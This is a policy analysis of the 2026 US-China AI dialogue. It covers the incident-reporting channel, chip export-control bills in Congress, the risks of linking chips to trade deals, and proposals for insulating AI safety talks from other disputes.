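Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said at the time that the dialogue would produce a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

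The presidents approved the plan in Washington later that week. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI), according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. In a 10 November speech, Bessent said they expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). None of this limits what either country may build, so the dialogue is still well short of an AI agreement.

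In May the presidents chartered a separate body for ordinary trade, the Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. It is working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction and has a working group on farm trade. Greer expected the list to include consumer and low-tech goods from China, and energy, farm and medical products from the United States. He hoped the two governments could treat these goods as "a class unto themselves" in future trade disputes, as reported in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. That would ring-fence goods such as soybeans and toys from disputes over other products.

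Advanced chips are hardly non-sensitive while they are under export control, so they fall outside the Board of Trade. That exclusion does not determine whether they belong in the AI dialogue.

### Is chip access on the AI agenda?

No official account places chips in the US-China talks on AI. Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. The fact sheet's passage on AI mentions the exchange of views and the incident channel but not chips. China's foreign ministry described the same two items, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and China's account of the November summit did not mention chips. Greer's remark is the best evidence, because the other accounts could have left chips out, but it covers only one meeting.

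This is a change from the Geneva talks of 2024, when Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of chip controls. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued for the change, telling AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". But Beijing still links chips to other matters. Its commerce ministry treats new chip controls as a breach of the two presidents' understanding, which makes chips part of the trade truce.

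The dialogue may already include a related dispute. Before the September talks, Pao (2026) reported in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* that the expected agenda included AI-directed cyberattacks, the sharing of threat intelligence between AI companies, and American complaints that Chinese firms copy American models through distillation. China has vowed to retaliate if Washington moves against Chinese AI companies over distillation. Cyberattacks by criminals threaten both countries, but distillation is a dispute between them, and discussing both in the same talks makes it easier for that dispute to delay the work on cyberattacks.

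Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the November summit in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump also announced the "joint guardrails", but set no date for negotiating them. The same week, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA reported. Bessent and Trump both talked about chip sales after the trip, but neither described them as a condition of the presidents' agreement on AI.

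### When the rival retaliates

Beijing has often answered an American measure with one on the same subject. On 12 September 2025 Washington blacklisted 23 Chinese companies, including two linked to supplying equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Hours before trade talks in Madrid on 14 September, Beijing announced two investigations, into imports of certain American chips and into American treatment of Chinese chipmakers, according to Business Today's *US, China hold trade talks in Madrid amid tech disputes* (2025). Both sides' measures concerned technology, and the talks went ahead.

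The issues did not stay separate for long. Washington's rule on subsidiaries led Beijing to restrict rare earths, and the truce that followed covered much more than those two measures. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports that China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a deal in which it also promised to buy soybeans and Washington halved a tariff over fentanyl. The investigations began as retaliation over chips and became something China could trade. A government that wants to keep chips out of bargaining therefore also has to decide how to respond when its rival creates new things to trade.

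The AI talks have survived better. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). It also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing told companies not to comply with those sanctions. The summit took place anyway and produced the AI dialogue. In November, the presidents discussed AI three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

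These cases suggest that the two governments can talk about AI during serious disputes, but talking requires them to give up little. It would be harder to protect an agreement in which China accepted limits on training in return for chips. Beijing would have accepted those limits only to get the chips, so suspending them would relieve it of a burden, and it might do so to respond to an arms sale to Taiwan. It would have less reason to close a channel for reporting AI accidents, because that would endanger China as well as the United States. Measures that both governments want for their own safety are therefore easier to keep separate from other disputes than concessions that one government makes only to get something in return.

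### When Congress adds conditions

In the 1970s the Jackson–Vanik amendment made Kissinger's trade offer conditional on emigration, a condition he had not wanted in the law. Congress is now close to restricting Trump's freedom to trade chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed people, that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three export-control bills into the final version of the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

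| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the president's bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas | He could not offer Blackwells during the ban |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | He could still offer chips, but only with monitoring |
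| Match Act | Start talks with allies on restricting chipmaking tools, then direct the administration to apply American controls abroad | He would find it harder to offer relief on those tools |

The Match Act has become slightly milder. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one lets them do so with American permission.

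Members of Congress are using the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, to limit Trump's use of chip access in package deals with other countries. Darrell West of Brookings argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the bill's money for defence and the Iran war, so he will have to accept nearly everything Congress puts in it. This gives Congress a way around his control of the agenda. He could veto a separate chip bill, but vetoing the defence bill would also block money he wants.

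The same method failed a year earlier. The Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that this time the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act and officials gave technical advice on the Match Act, though by 11 November the administration had not endorsed the bills. Democrats had also won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the scandal over Huang had made Nvidia a weaker ally.

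David Sacks opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January, endorsing a complaint on X that it would handicap Trump's ability to "strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). People who want chips kept out of bargaining would call that the bill's main benefit. If Trump cannot legally sell Blackwells, Beijing gains nothing by restricting minerals to get them from him. But a flat ban also stops him from offering Blackwells in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, so it blocks substantive linkage as well as unrelated trades, such as chips for soybeans.

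The ban may not restrict Trump much in practice. If it took effect at the end of 2026 and lasted 18 months, it would expire in mid-2028. Trump has suggested selling Blackwells in two or three years, which means late 2028 at the earliest. He could still bargain with the H200, which is a generation older than the Blackwell. The House committee's January version also let Congress stop a licence by joint resolution, but the president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

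Unlike Jackson–Vanik, the three bills set no conditions for the other government to meet. Beijing would not have to give in publicly, but it also could not earn relief by changing its behavior. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Match Act was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. Beijing could retaliate by withholding minerals, and Trump would have no power to suspend the law.

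Industry groups object that the bills would hurt sales in friendly countries too. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that a tracking requirement would discourage any export deal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Nvidia and others had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report where its processors are for government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

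### When leaders want results from a summit

China presented the September meeting as an eight-point consensus, and the results included the AI dialogue, the tariff plan and the trade council. The White House fact sheet covered AI, tariffs, rare earths, Iran and at least 10 million tonnes of American coal for China in both 2027 and 2028. Announcing these items together does not make one depend on another, and nobody has reported that China would have refused the AI dialogue without the tariff plan.

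The shared calendar is a bigger problem. The next AI exchange was due by November, when the presidents would meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. If a dispute had led Xi to cancel, the AI talks could have been left without a date. Beijing had reportedly made such a threat in September over arms for Taiwan. The presidents are also expected to settle the future of the tariff truce at their next meeting, in Miami in December, so they would be making any AI announcement there under pressure to rescue a trade deal.

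Huang also attended both the May and September meetings between Trump and Xi while he was running Nvidia. His presence does not show that the presidents bargained over chips, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to conclude that the subject was closed.

Yet a summit can also help a dialogue that would otherwise get no attention, because it gives officials a deadline to produce something on AI. The incident channel might have taken much longer without one. William Yang of the International Crisis Group doubted that officials had agreed on much detail in the Board of Trade's rules, which suggests that working-level talks can move slowly. Ring-fenced AI talks would need their own timetable and the presidents' continued support.

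### Separate negotiators

The simplest way to keep issues separate is to assign them to different officials. If the official who discusses AI incidents has no authority over chip licences, Chinese negotiators cannot get chips from him by refusing to discuss incidents. He also has no tariff deadline that would tempt him to trade away a safety measure.

The present arrangement nearly separates AI, trade and chip access on paper, but not in practice, because Bessent works on all three. He leads the AI talks, negotiates trade with He Lifeng, and runs the department that helped write the November rule on remote access. In May he said that the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, made decisions about H200 sales, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By November he was publicly complaining about Commerce's delays. Guo Shan of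 Hutong Research said that China could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to.

A better division would leave the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods to technical officials who handle nothing else, though this could still fail if either president overruled them. The same separation would not work for a trade of chips for AI limits, because someone in that negotiation has to be able to offer chips. Washington could give that negotiation, and anything else involving licences, to a joint team that includes the Commerce Department.

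### Legal criteria for licences

Congress could also write CSIS's rule into law. The Commerce Department could then loosen a chip control only after finding in writing that the chip had become less dangerous or that the safeguards on its use had improved. This would prevent most tactical linkage, such as loosening a control in return for a promise to buy soybeans. It would also give the president a ready reason to refuse when Beijing asked for chips in exchange for minerals.

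Officials could write the finding to suit the deal. In 2025 officials began to play down the H20's capabilities once they had to defend its sale, and a determined administration could do the same in a formal document. Nvidia would have no reason to challenge a licence it wanted, so the law would also have to let someone else object, such as a congressional committee or an independent technical panel.

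Numerical limits are harder to bend, but they become outdated. A chip that deserves a ban in 2026 may be ordinary by 2029, and if officials can adjust the limit as chips improve, they can also adjust it to make a deal at a summit. Congress would also need to decide how to treat agreements about AI. It could allow an exception to the ban on Blackwells for a country that accepted inspections, and require the administration to publish the terms. Reports of the three bills mention no such exception.

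### Small releases that Washington can stop

Washington could grant access to chips in stages, each tied to verified conduct on AI, to limit its loss if China cheated. Remote access through an American data centre company would suit this best. To keep the bargain separate from other issues, the two governments would also have to agree that only a breach of its AI terms could stop the next stage.

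That last condition is the hardest to believe. The power to cut off access protects Washington against cheating, but a president could also use it during an argument over Taiwan or tariffs. In the earlier hypothetical, chip access was worth 7 to China and the AI limit meant a loss of 5. If the exchange is spread over four quarters, China would lose 1.25 each quarter before receiving chips worth 1.75. If *r* is the chance that Washington will withhold a release for an unrelated reason, China gains on average only when 1.75 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1.25, which requires *r* to be below about 29 per cent. Beijing could reasonably estimate a higher chance, because Washington suspended existing licences for aviation equipment in 2025.

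An outside operator could hold the access for both governments and release it when inspectors reported compliance, but if the operator were an American company, Washington could still order it to stop. Washington could reduce the risk to China by releasing each batch at the start of a quarter, but it would risk China taking the batch and breaking the limit.

Verification could fail too. The tracking that the Chip Security Act requires would help show where a chip is, but not whether someone is using it to train a forbidden model. The November rule already requires a licence for supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, so Washington could use it to control the releases. The AI Overwatch Act may remove this option if its restrictions on remote access leave no room for licences.

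### A promise to keep talking

Both governments could publicly promise to continue AI safety talks during other disputes, much as Reagan sent his negotiators back to Geneva after the Soviet Union shot down an airliner. Suspending talks is an easy way for a government to show anger, and the promise would make suspending them more embarrassing. Junior officials would also know from the promise that they should answer an incident alert during a crisis, when a mistake about an AI system would be most dangerous.

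Bessent has come closest to making such a promise. He said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. But he did not say that talks would continue if Washington sold arms to Taiwan or Beijing cut off minerals, and he could not speak for Beijing.

A government that broke its promise to keep talking would face no penalty, so the promise would work best for measures that both governments already want. Fixed dates would make it more useful. If technical officials met every two months whether or not the presidents did, a missed meeting would be obvious, and a government could not quietly let the talks lapse by postponing a summit. But the promise could also become an excuse for inaction, because officials could point to regular meetings as progress while refusing any limit on AI.

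The two governments may soon need an incident channel. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and the trade truce expires a week later. If the Match Act has become law by then, Beijing will have a new grievance over chipmaking tools just as it must decide whether to renew its suspension of the rare-earth controls. Yang expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship from January, with China falling back on rare earths. A channel set up before then, with its own staff and meeting dates, would have a better chance of surviving than one that still depended on the next summit.
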